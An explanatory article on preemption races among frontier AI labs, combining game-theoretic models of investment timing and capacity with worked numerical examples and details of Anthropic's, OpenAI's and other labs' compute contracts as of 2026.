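# Preemption races between frontier AI developers: when the first mover invests earlier and trains more

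## What is a preemption race, and what do AI labs commit to when they invest?

A preemption race is a competition in which firms invest earlier than they would like because a rival may go first if they wait. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, often years before they can know what their customers will want. They may do so because the computing is worth having that early or because they fear that a rival will get ahead of them, and it is impossible to tell which from the size of the contracts alone.

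Preemption means committing early to keep a rival from committing first. Suppose two labs are each deciding when to order a large computing cluster, meaning one or more data centres full of specialised chips that work together. With no rival, each would order in 2029, when chips will do more for the same money and the lab will have a better idea of demand. But suppose also that the lab with the earlier cluster will have the better product for a while and will win customers who are slow to leave. If one lab plans to order in 2029, the other does better by ordering in 2028. Expecting this, the lab that planned on 2029 considers 2027 instead.

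The lab that commits first is the first mover, or leader. The follower sees the leader's order and then picks its own date and size. A lab with a mediocre model can be the first mover if it signs earlier, because the labels depend only on timing. An equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither lab would gain by changing its own plan while the other's stays the same. "Both order in 2029" is not an equilibrium here, since either lab would gain by ordering a year earlier. The labs keep moving their dates earlier until a lab would rather be second than order any earlier. If one lab orders at that date, and does so only because the other otherwise would, the outcome is a preemption equilibrium. This assumes that going first has an advantage. If customers switch freely between labs, both can wait for 2029, and there is no preemption race however much they spend.

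Economists have other models for rivalries that look similar. In a patent race, firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but no firm can choose the date. In a contest, each firm's chance or share of a prize rises with its own spending and falls with its rival's, and the money is spent whatever the outcome. In a war of attrition, the reverse of a preemption race, waiting costs money and the prize goes to the firm that holds out longest. AI labs plausibly face a mixture of these. The preemption part is distinct in that a lab changes when it invests because of what a rival would do if the lab waited.

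### When, how much, and for what

A lab that invests in computing chooses when to commit, how much capacity to take on, and how to divide that capacity between training and inference. These choices are separate, so a lab could order a small amount of capacity early or a large amount late, and it could use a huge cluster mostly to serve customers.

A lab commits to an investment when it signs the contract for compute. Much of what outsiders know about a lab's contracts comes from the prospectus (a Form S-1) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a rival that waits for the cluster to switch on reacts a year or more late.

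Capacity is the computing power that a lab owns or has under contract. It can be measured in chips, gigawatts of electricity or dollars, but these measures can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the data centres OpenAI rents roughly tripled in size, from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Over the same year, OpenAI's computing power rose more than fourfold, from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

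In training, a computer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well, and further rounds refine it for particular tasks. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. The training share is the part of a lab's capacity used for developing models, including research experiments, rather than serving customers.

Training is a fixed cost because it does not depend on how many people later use the model. Inference costs grow with use because every answer takes some computing. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent (invented numbers). After ten billion answers, the lab has spent $100 million on inference, and training has cost ten cents per answer. After a trillion answers, it has spent $10 billion on inference, and training has cost a tenth of a cent per answer.

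The distinction is less clear in a lab's accounts, because a lab that has rented chips for five years pays for them whether or not anybody sends requests. Its inference bill is therefore partly fixed in the short run. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of its revenue a year later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company attributed the fall in this ratio to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance.

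Labs put so much money into training largely because of the scaling law, an observed regularity that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. In its simplest form, the error equals L + a·C^(−b), where C is training compute, L is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If b is 0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute cuts the error above the floor by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the predictability attracts investment because a lab can forecast how well a very expensive run will do before paying for it.

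A scaling law forecasts a model's prediction error, not its revenue. A rival with the same compute and similar methods can expect much the same improvement, so the law gives a lab a reason to spend on training but not a reason to spend before its rival does. The evidence that more compute still helps is good but limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that more computing in initial training continued to improve models, while a growing part of the gains came from later refinement and from letting models use more computing as they answer. Labs can now use inference as well as training to get better answers, which makes the line between the two uses of capacity less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, hold its pace or speed up dramatically, so a lab signing a contract that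 runs past 2030 faces a lot of uncertainty.

### Which commitments are hard to undo

A commitment is irreversible to the extent that a lab cannot get its money back by changing its mind. Only irreversible commitments give a rival much reason to change its plans. A lab that announces a cluster may still cancel it next month if doing so costs nothing. Once the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the cluster, using it costs little extra, so the rival should expect the lab to use it heavily.

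Power contracts bind labs the longest. Some of Anthropic's arrangements for dedicated power and data centres run for an initial 20 years and include take-or-pay terms, under which the buyer pays whether or not it takes delivery, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom run for five years. Chips are also easier to repurpose than a gas plant built to supply one tenant. Long cloud leases fall between chip leases and power contracts. In November 2026, for instance, OpenAI leased 457 megawatts of capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

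Cloud contracts vary widely in how firmly they bind the customer. Under pay-as-you-go contracts, a customer rents chips by the hour and can stop at any time, but large customers often negotiate a minimum spend instead (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon are among the stricter ones, because the company must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. But either side can end its contract with SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals or include termination rights. Headline totals, such as the $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion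 Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), combine all these types of commitment, so they overstate how much a rival should treat as settled.

Labs can also commit in stages. Anthropic describes its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It runs its models on four families of chips, and a building it leases today can take whichever of them is available when construction finishes. Such a lab moves early on the building but keeps some freedom to wait on the chips, which are the most expensive item in an AI data centre.

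Real commitments are weaker than the ones in economic models for two reasons. First, a rival has to be able to see them. The terms of Anthropic's contracts became public only with the prospectus, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a rough tally by investors, lists $688 billion of OpenAI contracts for which no public document shows whether OpenAI could cancel. Second, a lab can spend money it can't recover and still be free to change how it uses what it bought. xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, with chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. xAI could not have got the construction money back, but a competitor that took the building as a commitment to train bigger xAI models would have been wrong.

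The share of capacity used for training is even more flexible, at least where the same chips can handle both training and inference. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that moves its work between different chips and clouds. A lab can commit to capacity for years and still revise a declared plan to devote most of it to training.

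### Who owns the capacity, and who pays

So far, "the lab invests" has simplified an arrangement that involves other companies. Carpinelli and colleagues divide the industry into hardware vendors, which sell chips and servers; cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out their capacity; and AI labs, which train models and sell access to them. The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Meta is close to them in scale but builds mainly for its own use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from such companies, while the labs inside Google and Meta mostly use capacity their parent companies own.

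The table lists the main pairings as of November 2026. It uses the amended figures for Anthropic's cloud minimums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Lab | Supplier | What the lab has agreed to pay | Can the lab leave? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Terms not public | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Terms not public | AIStockWire |
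| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | Sean; Zinner |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Zinner |
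| Google DeepMind | Google | The parent company pays | Internal decision | Epoch AI |
| Meta's AI lab | Mostly Meta | The parent company pays, and also rents from other clouds | Internal decision for what Meta owns | Epoch AI |

In the rented pairings, the supplier and its lenders generally finance construction, and the lab pays over the following years. Oracle announced in November 2026, after raising $20 billion, that it had full funding for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so its own capital spending shows almost none of its early moves.

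Labs also get some of their money from the suppliers they pay for computing. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more on conditions, while Amazon will release up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. In the usual preemption model, one firm picks a date and bears the loss if it picks badly. Here the lab shares that risk with its suppliers and their creditors, which may make it willing to order sooner. The lab still bears substantial risk itself. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, but the company must pay its largest cloud bills regardless.

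The suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, and might learn enough about Anthropic's requirements to inform their own strategies. As a supplier, Google can see the size of a rival's order before the public does.

### More than two labs

A two-firm model is tractable and, for some purposes, a reasonable approximation, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of the contract value in AIStockWire's tally. But the tally covers only signed contracts, so it leaves out whatever Google and Meta build for themselves.

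Deterring one rival is worth less when there are several labs. If an early order by Anthropic persuaded OpenAI to build a smaller cluster, Google or Meta could build the missing capacity instead, and Anthropic would have paid for a benefit it had to share. But with more rivals, it is also more likely that one of them is about to invest, which makes waiting riskier. Which effect is larger depends on how the later entrants divide the market, which a two-firm model does not cover.

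It also leaves out the market for chips and power, where every lab's order affects all the others. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. An early order can therefore hurt rivals by raising their costs, even if it takes no customers from them. This effect is limited, because the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. A lab that found one supplier sold out could still try to outbid another buyer elsewhere.

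## Why would a firm invest before the date that suits it best?

The standard models of preemption describe firms deciding when to adopt a new production technology, and they fit a lab ordering a computing cluster reasonably well. Each of two firms can make one investment of a fixed size, so it chooses when to invest but not how much to build. The longer a firm waits, the less it pays, but it gives up the profit it could have earned in the meantime.

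### When firms fix their dates in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed this trade-off for two firms that learn of a cost-saving innovation at the same time. Each firm picks its adoption date at the start and cannot change it later. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, points out that this amounts to assuming that neither firm ever finds out what the other has done.

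An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Neither firm earns anything before it invests. While only one firm has invested, it earns 10 a year, and once both have invested, each earns 4 a year. The investment costs 100 at the start, and the cost falls by 20 per cent a year. Both firms discount future money at 10 per cent a year. (These are continuous rates, so after t years the cost is 100e^(−0.2t), and a payment of 1 is worth e^(−0.1t) today.)

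The follower loses 4 in profit for each year it waits. Waiting also saves it money, because the cost of investing falls by 20 per cent a year and the firm earns 10 per cent a year on the capital it has not yet spent. Together these save it 30 per cent of the current cost per year. The follower should invest when that saving has shrunk to 4. This happens when the cost reaches 13.3, after ln(7.5)/0.2 or about 10.1 years. In today's money, its profits from then on are worth 14.6 and its investment costs 4.9, so following is worth 9.7.

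The first mover gives up 10 a year by waiting, rather than 4, so it invests sooner. It invests when thirty per cent of the cost equals 10, which happens when the cost has fallen to 33.3, after ln(3)/0.2 or about 5.5 years. It then has the market to itself for 4.6 years. In present value, those years are worth 21.2, the shared market afterwards is worth 14.6, and the investment costs 19.2, which leaves 16.6.

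In Reinganum's equilibrium, one firm invests at 5.5 years and the other at 10.1. The firms are identical, but one ends up with 16.6 and the other with 9.7, and the model doesn't determine which firm gets which. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that many identical firms also adopt one after another.

The second firm doesn't take the lead by investing at 5.4 years, because its rival has committed to investing at 5.5 years whatever happens. If it did, it would have the market to itself for about a month, and its investment would be worth only 3.8.

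### When each firm can react

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) drops the assumption that firms commit in advance. In its model, each firm sees at once whether the other has invested and can change its plans. Suppose again that one firm plans to invest at 5.5 years and the other jumps in at 5.4. The first firm sees that it has lost the lead and that investing at 5.5 no longer makes sense, so it waits until 10.1 years, as any follower would. The firm that jumped in therefore has the market to itself for more than four years, and its investment is worth 16.6 instead of 3.8.

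This is why the ability to react sets off the undercutting described earlier. If the first mover invests at date T, before 10.1 years, its value is

100e^(−0.1T) − 100e^(−0.3T) − 21.9.

The first term is the present value of earning 10 a year forever from date T, the second is the cost of the investment, and 21.9 is what the first mover loses when the follower arrives. The follower's value is 9.7 whatever T is, because it earns nothing before year 10.1.

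| First investment, in years | Cost at that date | First mover's value today | Follower's value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.49 | 33.3 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| 4.00 | 44.9 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| 3.00 | 54.9 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 2.66 | 58.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 2.00 | 67.0 | 5.1 | 9.7 |

At three years, leading is still better than following, so a firm that expects its rival to invest then will invest a little earlier. This undercutting stops at about 2.7 years, where leading and following are worth the same. Any earlier, following is the better choice, and at two years it is much better. In the preemption equilibrium, one firm invests at about 2.7 years and the other follows at 10.1 years.

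The threat of preemption cuts the first mover's value from 16.6 to 9.7, even though the firm is alone in the market for much longer. Investing 2.8 years sooner adds 18.9 to the present value of its profit but 25.7 to the present value of its investment cost.

Fudenberg and Tirole called this result rent equalisation, because competition to go first continues until leading pays no more than following. Each firm still expects a profit of 9.7. Fudenberg and Tirole proved the result for two firms and showed that it does not hold in general for more than two, so it is a less secure guide to an industry with four or five large labs.

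### Who goes first if the firms are identical?

At 2.7 years, each firm is indifferent between leading and following, but both strongly prefer not to invest at the same moment. If both invested then, each would pay 58.7 for a market that yields only 4 a year and lose 14.3 in today's money.

Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, explain Fudenberg and Tirole's solution as a game of "grab the dollar" that takes no time to play. In each round, each firm grabs the lead with some probability. If exactly one firm grabs, it invests and leads. If both grab, both invest, and if neither does, they play another round. In equilibrium, each firm grabs with the probability that makes its rival indifferent between grabbing and holding back. This probability is (L − F)/(L − M), where L is the value of leading, F is the value of following and M is the value when both invest at once.

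At 2.7 years L equals F, so each firm's probability of grabbing in a given round is close to zero. One firm will eventually grab, with each equally likely to lead, and the chance that both grab in the same round is also close to zero. If the firms reached year four with neither having invested, each would grab with a probability of about 29 per cent per round, and the chance that both ended up investing in the same round would be 17 per cent. That risk is just large enough to cancel the benefit of leading at the better date, so each firm would still expect 9.7.

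The result depends on each firm being sure that its rival wants to lead. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, assumed instead that each firm thinks its rival might be an imitator, which will follow but never go first. A firm that wants to lead can then hold back, and its rival, seeing no move, becomes more confident that the firm is an imitator. Both firms wait for a while and then invest at a random date, no later than a first mover would if it could not be preempted. Hendricks showed that even small doubts can preserve a large part of the gains from waiting.

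In the example above, these doubts preserve very little. If each firm thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is an imitator, the earliest investment comes about three weeks later, and each firm's expected value rises from 9.7 to 10.1. Doubts have a larger effect when the follower also gains from a later first investment, which it does not here. Hendricks also cited an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey on a similar game, in which theory predicts that the first player will end the game immediately. That happened in only 37 of 662 games. People evidently don't always follow the undercutting argument to its conclusion, though the subjects had far less at stake than a lab does.

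### When both firms can wait

The example left out the existing business that most firms could lose. Suppose each firm earns 3 a year before either invests, that this falls to zero if its rival invests first, and that the other numbers stay the same. Investing first now adds only 7 a year to a firm's profit, and once both have invested, each earns just 1 a year more than at the start.

The firms would now do best to wait 17 years, until the cost has fallen to 3.3, and then invest at the same time. This plan is worth 31.2 to each firm. A firm that broke away would invest at about 7.3 years and get 30.6, so neither has a reason to break away, and joint late adoption is an equilibrium. The race to invest at 2.7 years is still an equilibrium too, but it is worth only 16.8 to each firm.

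Firms can wait together only if their existing profits are substantial. With these numbers, those profits must be at least 2.8 a year, or 70 per cent of what each firm earns after both have invested. A rival's investment must also reduce them. Steg (2016) showed in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that firms that would gain by going first cannot otherwise wait together, so they race in a new market where nobody earns anything yet.

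When racing and joint waiting are both possible outcomes, Fudenberg and Tirole considered joint waiting the more reasonable prediction, since both firms prefer it. But a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by holding back. The labs have large revenues to lose, which favors waiting, but joint waiting also requires that new capacity add little to profits once every lab has it. The recent growth of Anthropic's revenue suggests that labs expect new capacity to add a great deal.

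### When the future is uncertain

So far the firms have known exactly what they would earn, but a lab ordering a cluster does not, which gives it another reason to wait. Suppose a cluster costs 100, and in a year the lab will learn whether it is worth 180 or 60, with equal probability. If the lab builds now, its expected gain is 120 − 100 = 20. If it waits and builds only after good news, it has an even chance of gaining 80, which is worth about 36 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The difference of 16 is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from learning more before making a commitment the lab can't undo. But if a rival would take the market in the meantime and leave the lab with, say, 10, building now is the better choice.

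The longer example can also include uncertainty. Steg showed that a model with falling costs can be rewritten as one with a fixed cost and growing profits. With the cost fixed at 100, profits growing by 20 per cent a year and a discount rate of 30 per cent, the example gives exactly the same dates and values as before. If the growth of profits then fluctuates, with a volatility of 30 per cent a year, each firm waits until profits are high enough rather than for a set date.

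| | Without fluctuations | With fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit of a sole adopter when a first mover safe from preemption invests | 30 | 36 |
| The same, under threat of preemption | 17 | 20 |
| Value today of leading, safe from preemption | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Value today of leading under threat, and of following | 9.7 | 12.5 |

Uncertainty makes the first mover more patient in both cases, but the threat of preemption still nearly halves the profit at which it invests and destroys about a third of the value of leading. Some option value survives because the follower can wait without risk of preemption once the leader has invested, and rent equalisation gives the leader the same value as the follower.

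Other models differ on how a rival affects a firm's willingness to wait. In *Investment, uncertainty and pre-emption*, the return a single firm requires before investing rises without limit as uncertainty grows, but the return required by a leader facing a rival has a ceiling. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found two kinds of equilibrium in a model of rival research projects. In one, a firm invests before its rival and competition reduces the option value of waiting. In the other, both firms wait even longer than a single firm would. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* describes a case in which firms race when uncertainty is low but can both do better by investing together when it is high. Greater uncertainty about demand for AI could therefore prevent a race rather than just slow it.

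Uncertainty can also start a race when demand is falling. Grenadier (1996), in *The Strategic Exercise of Options*, used a model of property development to explain why building booms sometimes start in such markets. In the model, two owners collect rent from old buildings. Each can pay for a new one, which takes time to construct and reduces the rent on the other's old building. When demand is high, either owner would respond to the other's new building by starting one at once, so neither gains by going first. If demand then falls, the second owner would wait a while before following. The first to build would have the only new building for a time, so both owners rush to be first.

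Steg found a gap in this argument. Grenadier assumed that an owner should wait whenever following is currently worth more than leading, but that condition doesn't guarantee that waiting is best. The boom in a falling market can occur only if a new building reduces the rent of the old one next door by a large enough share. Otherwise at least one owner would already have built while demand was high. When the loss is that large, the owners may be able to avoid the race by waiting and building together, which both would prefer.

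In all of these models, each firm invests only once, whereas a lab orders capacity repeatedly. Two models of repeated investment give quite different results. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), firms can invest in steps as small as they like and respond to each other's steps. If they follow simple rules such as "invest whenever demand passes this level", the fear of preemption drives the net value of further investment to zero, as under perfect competition. Firms can preserve some option value, but only with more complicated strategies. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* considers larger steps in a growing market and finds that, over a broad range of realistic conditions, firms lose no profit to preemption. The 2.7 years in the example should not be taken as typical of firms that invest repeatedly.

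### What preemption requires, and whether AI labs meet the conditions

The threat of preemption brings investment forward substantially only if being alone in the market is much more profitable than sharing it. If a sole adopter in the example earned 5 a year instead of 10, the threat would move the first investment only from year 9.0 to year 8.0 and cost the first mover just 0.2. Benefits of going second weaken the race further. In *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019), the follower pays less and can see how the leader's investment turned out, so firms may race only in certain ranges of demand.

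How much a frontier AI lab gains by arriving first is uncertain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market by the same factor. If that factor is modest, for instance because customers can switch to a later model, arriving first helps but doesn't settle who leads. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) classifies the race to release models as a preemption game, because a firm whose rivals keep pace would rather jump ahead or fall back than stay level. This supports preemption in releasing models, which differs from preemption in ordering data centres.

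For a firm to invest early, its rival's costs also have to be fairly close to its own. Suppose the same investment costs one firm in the original example 30 per cent more than the other. The lower-cost firm then only needs to invest just before its rival would be willing to, at about 4.6 years, and it keeps nearly all of the advantage of leading. By Steg's formula, once the rival's cost is more than about 72 per cent higher, the threat of preemption disappears and the lower-cost firm waits for the date that suits it best.

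A small lead can matter more in a patent race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start may make the other firm give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leap ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic seem close enough to threaten each other, since both rent computing power from large cloud companies and have signed contracts of similar size. Google may have a cost advantage over both because it owns its data centres.

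A rival must also see the investment in time to change its own plans. For the firm that jumped in at 5.4 years, whether the rival did so made the difference between 3.8 and 16.6. Slow reactions can make firms more patient, but they also make joint waiting harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that when AI developers try to hold back together, a longer lag makes breaking away more tempting, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The labs only partly meet the condition that rivals see investments in time, because they keep many contract terms private. They could also both place large orders before either had seen the other's. In the grab-the-dollar game, such a collision is very unlikely at 2.7 years.

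Finally, the leader's commitment has to be binding. The follower in the example waits until 10.1 years because it knows the leader will not withdraw. If it thought the leader might cancel, it would have less reason to wait, and investing first would be worth less to the leader. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon are firm enough to deter a rival, but its conditional and cancellable contracts should deter one much less.

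## Does the firm that moves first also build more?

The firms in the previous section chose when to invest but not how much to build. When they choose both, a firm that invests early has a reason to build less, because the market is still small and supports little capacity. But capacity is hard to get rid of, so the first mover also has a reason to build extra to discourage its rival.

### Capacity as a threat

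Suppose the price in a market is 90 minus the total output of two firms. A unit of capacity costs 30, and running it costs nothing. If both firms build at the same time, each builds 20 units and earns 400. If one firm builds first, it does better by building 30. The follower then does best to build 15, so the first mover earns 450 and the follower earns 225.

The first mover gains because the follower sees its 30 units and knows they will stay in place. If the follower expected the first mover to cut back to 20 units, it would build 20 itself.

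The economist Michael Spence proposed in 1977 that an established firm could use spare capacity to keep a rival out. Suppose a rival must pay a further 50 to enter this market, and the established firm owns 50 units. If the established firm ran all of them after the rival entered, the rival's best option would be to build 5 units and earn 25. That is less than the cost of entering, so the rival stays out. The established firm then runs 45 units, the most profitable number for a firm that has no rival and has already paid for its capacity, and holds 5 in reserve.

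Dixit (1979, published as a journal article in 1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined what the established firm would do if the rival entered anyway. In the example, it would run 40 units and leave 10 idle, because running more would push the price down too far. The rival could then build 10 units, earn 100 and cover its entry cost. A rival that works this out will enter, so the 10 idle units do not deter entry. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* describe Spence's equilibrium as not subgame-perfect, meaning that it relied on a threat the firm would not want to carry out.

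Capacity can still deter entry if the owner would use it after a rival entered. If entry cost 150 instead of 50, the established firm would need only about 36 units to keep the rival out, and it would run all of them if the rival entered. A monopolist with no potential rival would build 30, so this is the textbook case of building too much to deter entry.

Idle capacity can sometimes deter entry. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) found that it can do so when demand is growing, since a firm may have good reason to run a plant next year that it doesn't need now. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that it can also do so when firms compete on price and need time to build.

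An AI lab with a take-or-pay contract has little reason to leave chips idle, but unlike Dixit's firm, it can rent them to a rival, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

### Choosing the date and the size together

Huisman and Kort (2015), in *Strategic capacity investment under uncertainty*, combined this kind of deterrence with a preemption race. Two firms can each invest once, at any date and in any amount. The formulas below come from an earlier version, Huisman and Kort (2009), in *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty*. The price is

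X(1 − ηQ),

where Q is the total capacity of both firms, η is how strongly capacity depresses the price, and X is the level of demand. X follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that it grows at a steady average rate but fluctuates randomly around it in percentage terms. Both firms always run everything they own.

If η = 1, capacity costs 1 per unit, the discount rate is 10 per cent and growth averages 2 per cent a year, a profit that starts at 1 a year is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5.

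Uncertainty enters through a number β, the positive root of

½σ²β² + (μ − ½σ²)β − r = 0,

where σ is the volatility of demand, μ its growth rate and r the discount rate. A payment of 1 that arrives when demand first reaches some higher level X₂ is worth (X/X₂)^β today. Greater volatility lowers β, and so does faster growth, which makes it less costly to wait for high demand. A volatility of 24.5 per cent a year gives β = 2.

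The follower moves last, so its decision is the simplest. Suppose the first mover has Q₁ units and the follower enters with Q₂. The follower's gain is then XQ₂(1 − Q₁ − Q₂)/0.08 − Q₂. Each unit it adds lowers the price of all its other units, so at any given date it builds until X(1 − Q₁ − 2Q₂) = 0.08. It also has to choose the date. A price of 0.08 would just cover the cost of a unit, but the follower values the chance to learn more and waits for a price β/(β − 1) times as high, which is 0.16 here. Solving the two conditions together gives

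Q₂ = (1 − Q₁)/(β + 1) and X₂ = 0.08(β + 1)/[(β − 1)(1 − Q₁)].

A monopolist faces the same problem with Q₁ = 0. With β = 2, it waits until X = 0.24 and builds 0.333.

The formulas also show how deterrence works. A larger Q₁ raises the level of demand at which the follower enters and lowers the amount it builds. If the first mover builds 0.232 instead of 0.182, the follower waits for demand of about 0.31 instead of 0.29 and builds 0.256 instead of 0.273. But the first mover cannot make the threshold infinite without building a full unit of capacity, at which point the price is zero. It can only delay the follower. (Demand may never reach the threshold for other reasons. In this example, there is a 19 per cent chance that it never gets to 0.31.)

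Dixit's objection has little effect on the result in this example. Running capacity costs nothing, and either firm would lose revenue by leaving a unit idle, so each would choose to run at full capacity anyway. If running costs were substantial, the firms might not do so. Wen, in *Strategic Capacity Investment under Uncertainty with Volume Flexibility*, found that the first mover has more reason to let the follower enter immediately if the follower can run below capacity.

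### How the race limits the first mover's size

The value of going first at demand X with Q₁ units is

XQ₁(1 − Q₁)/0.08 − Q₁ − (X/X₂)^β · Q₁/(β − 1).

The first two terms are the value to the first mover of having the market to itself forever, minus the cost of building. The last term is what it loses when the follower arrives. For each X, the first mover picks the Q₁ that maximizes the total.

If nobody could preempt it, the first mover would wait until X = 0.24 and build 0.333, just as a monopolist would. It has a reason to build less because it expects to share the market later, and a reason to build more because doing so makes the follower invest later and build less. With this demand curve, these two incentives cancel out.

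Under the threat of preemption, each firm moves its investment date ahead of the other's until leading is worth no more than following. With β = 2, this happens at X = 0.166. The first mover builds 0.232 at that point, and the follower enters later and builds more.

| | Invests at X (volatility 24.5%) | Builds | Invests at X (volatility 62%) | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.61 | 0.435 |
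| First mover safe from preemption | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.61 | 0.435 |
| Its follower | 0.36 | 0.222 | 1.09 | 0.246 |
| First mover under threat | 0.17 | 0.232 | 0.29 | 0.321 |
| Its follower | 0.31 | 0.256 | 0.90 | 0.295 |

So at the lower volatility, the firm that wins the race ends up smaller than its rival. *Strategic Capacity Investment Under uncertainty* (2013), another version of the work, explains that preemption makes the first firm invest "so soon that a large capacity cannot be afforded". In the example, the first mover invests at a price of about 0.13, while every other firm in the first two columns waits for 0.16.

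The race also helps the follower, unlike when sizes were fixed. At X = 0.166, the follower's value is 0.047 if the first mover is safe from preemption and 0.072 if it is not, because a first mover that has to hurry leaves more of the market free. The first mover's value falls from 0.089 to 0.072.

At a volatility of 62 per cent (β = 1.3), the order reverses and the first mover builds more than the follower. Greater uncertainty makes both firms wait longer, so the market is much larger when the first mover invests than it would be at lower volatility. The follower then waits for demand to roughly triple, which has only about a 36 per cent chance of ever happening. A first mover that makes a large investment therefore has a good chance of keeping the market to itself for a very long time.

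The first mover builds more than the follower when β is below about 1.55, which corresponds to volatility above about 40 per cent. Fast growth can have the same effect, because how much each firm builds depends on volatility and growth only through β. With no uncertainty, β is the discount rate divided by the growth rate, so in this example the first mover would build more if demand were certain to grow by more than about 6.5 per cent a year.

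The market for AI is both uncertain and growing fast, so the model, taken at face value, predicts that a lab that invests first will also build more than its follower. But the formulas assume that growth continues at the same rate forever and that this rate is below the discount rate. AI demand has recently grown faster than the discount rate, so its recent growth rate can't be used in the model. A rate that labs could expect indefinitely would be much lower and harder to estimate.

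If the market is already large when firms first get the chance to invest (X = 0.48 or above, with β = 2), the first mover no longer tries to delay its rival, because doing so would take too much capacity. Both firms invest at once, and the first mover builds twice as much as the follower (0.417 against 0.208 at X = 0.48), so moving first clearly means building more here, unlike in the race. Something similar could happen if a technical advance suddenly created demand for AI that nobody had built for, although two labs that both tried to be first could easily order too much capacity between them.

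### More than what?

Huisman and Kort's 2015 article concludes that the first investor "overinvests" when it tries to deter its rival, yet that investor builds less than a monopolist would. The findings are consistent because "overinvests" is relative to a benchmark other than the monopolist.

| Capacity | Volatility 24.5% | Volatility 62% |
|---|---|---|
| First mover under threat of preemption | 0.232 | 0.321 |
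| The same firm, if it ignored its effect on the follower | 0.182 | 0.240 |
| A firm with no rival, made to invest at the same X | 0.259 | 0.362 |
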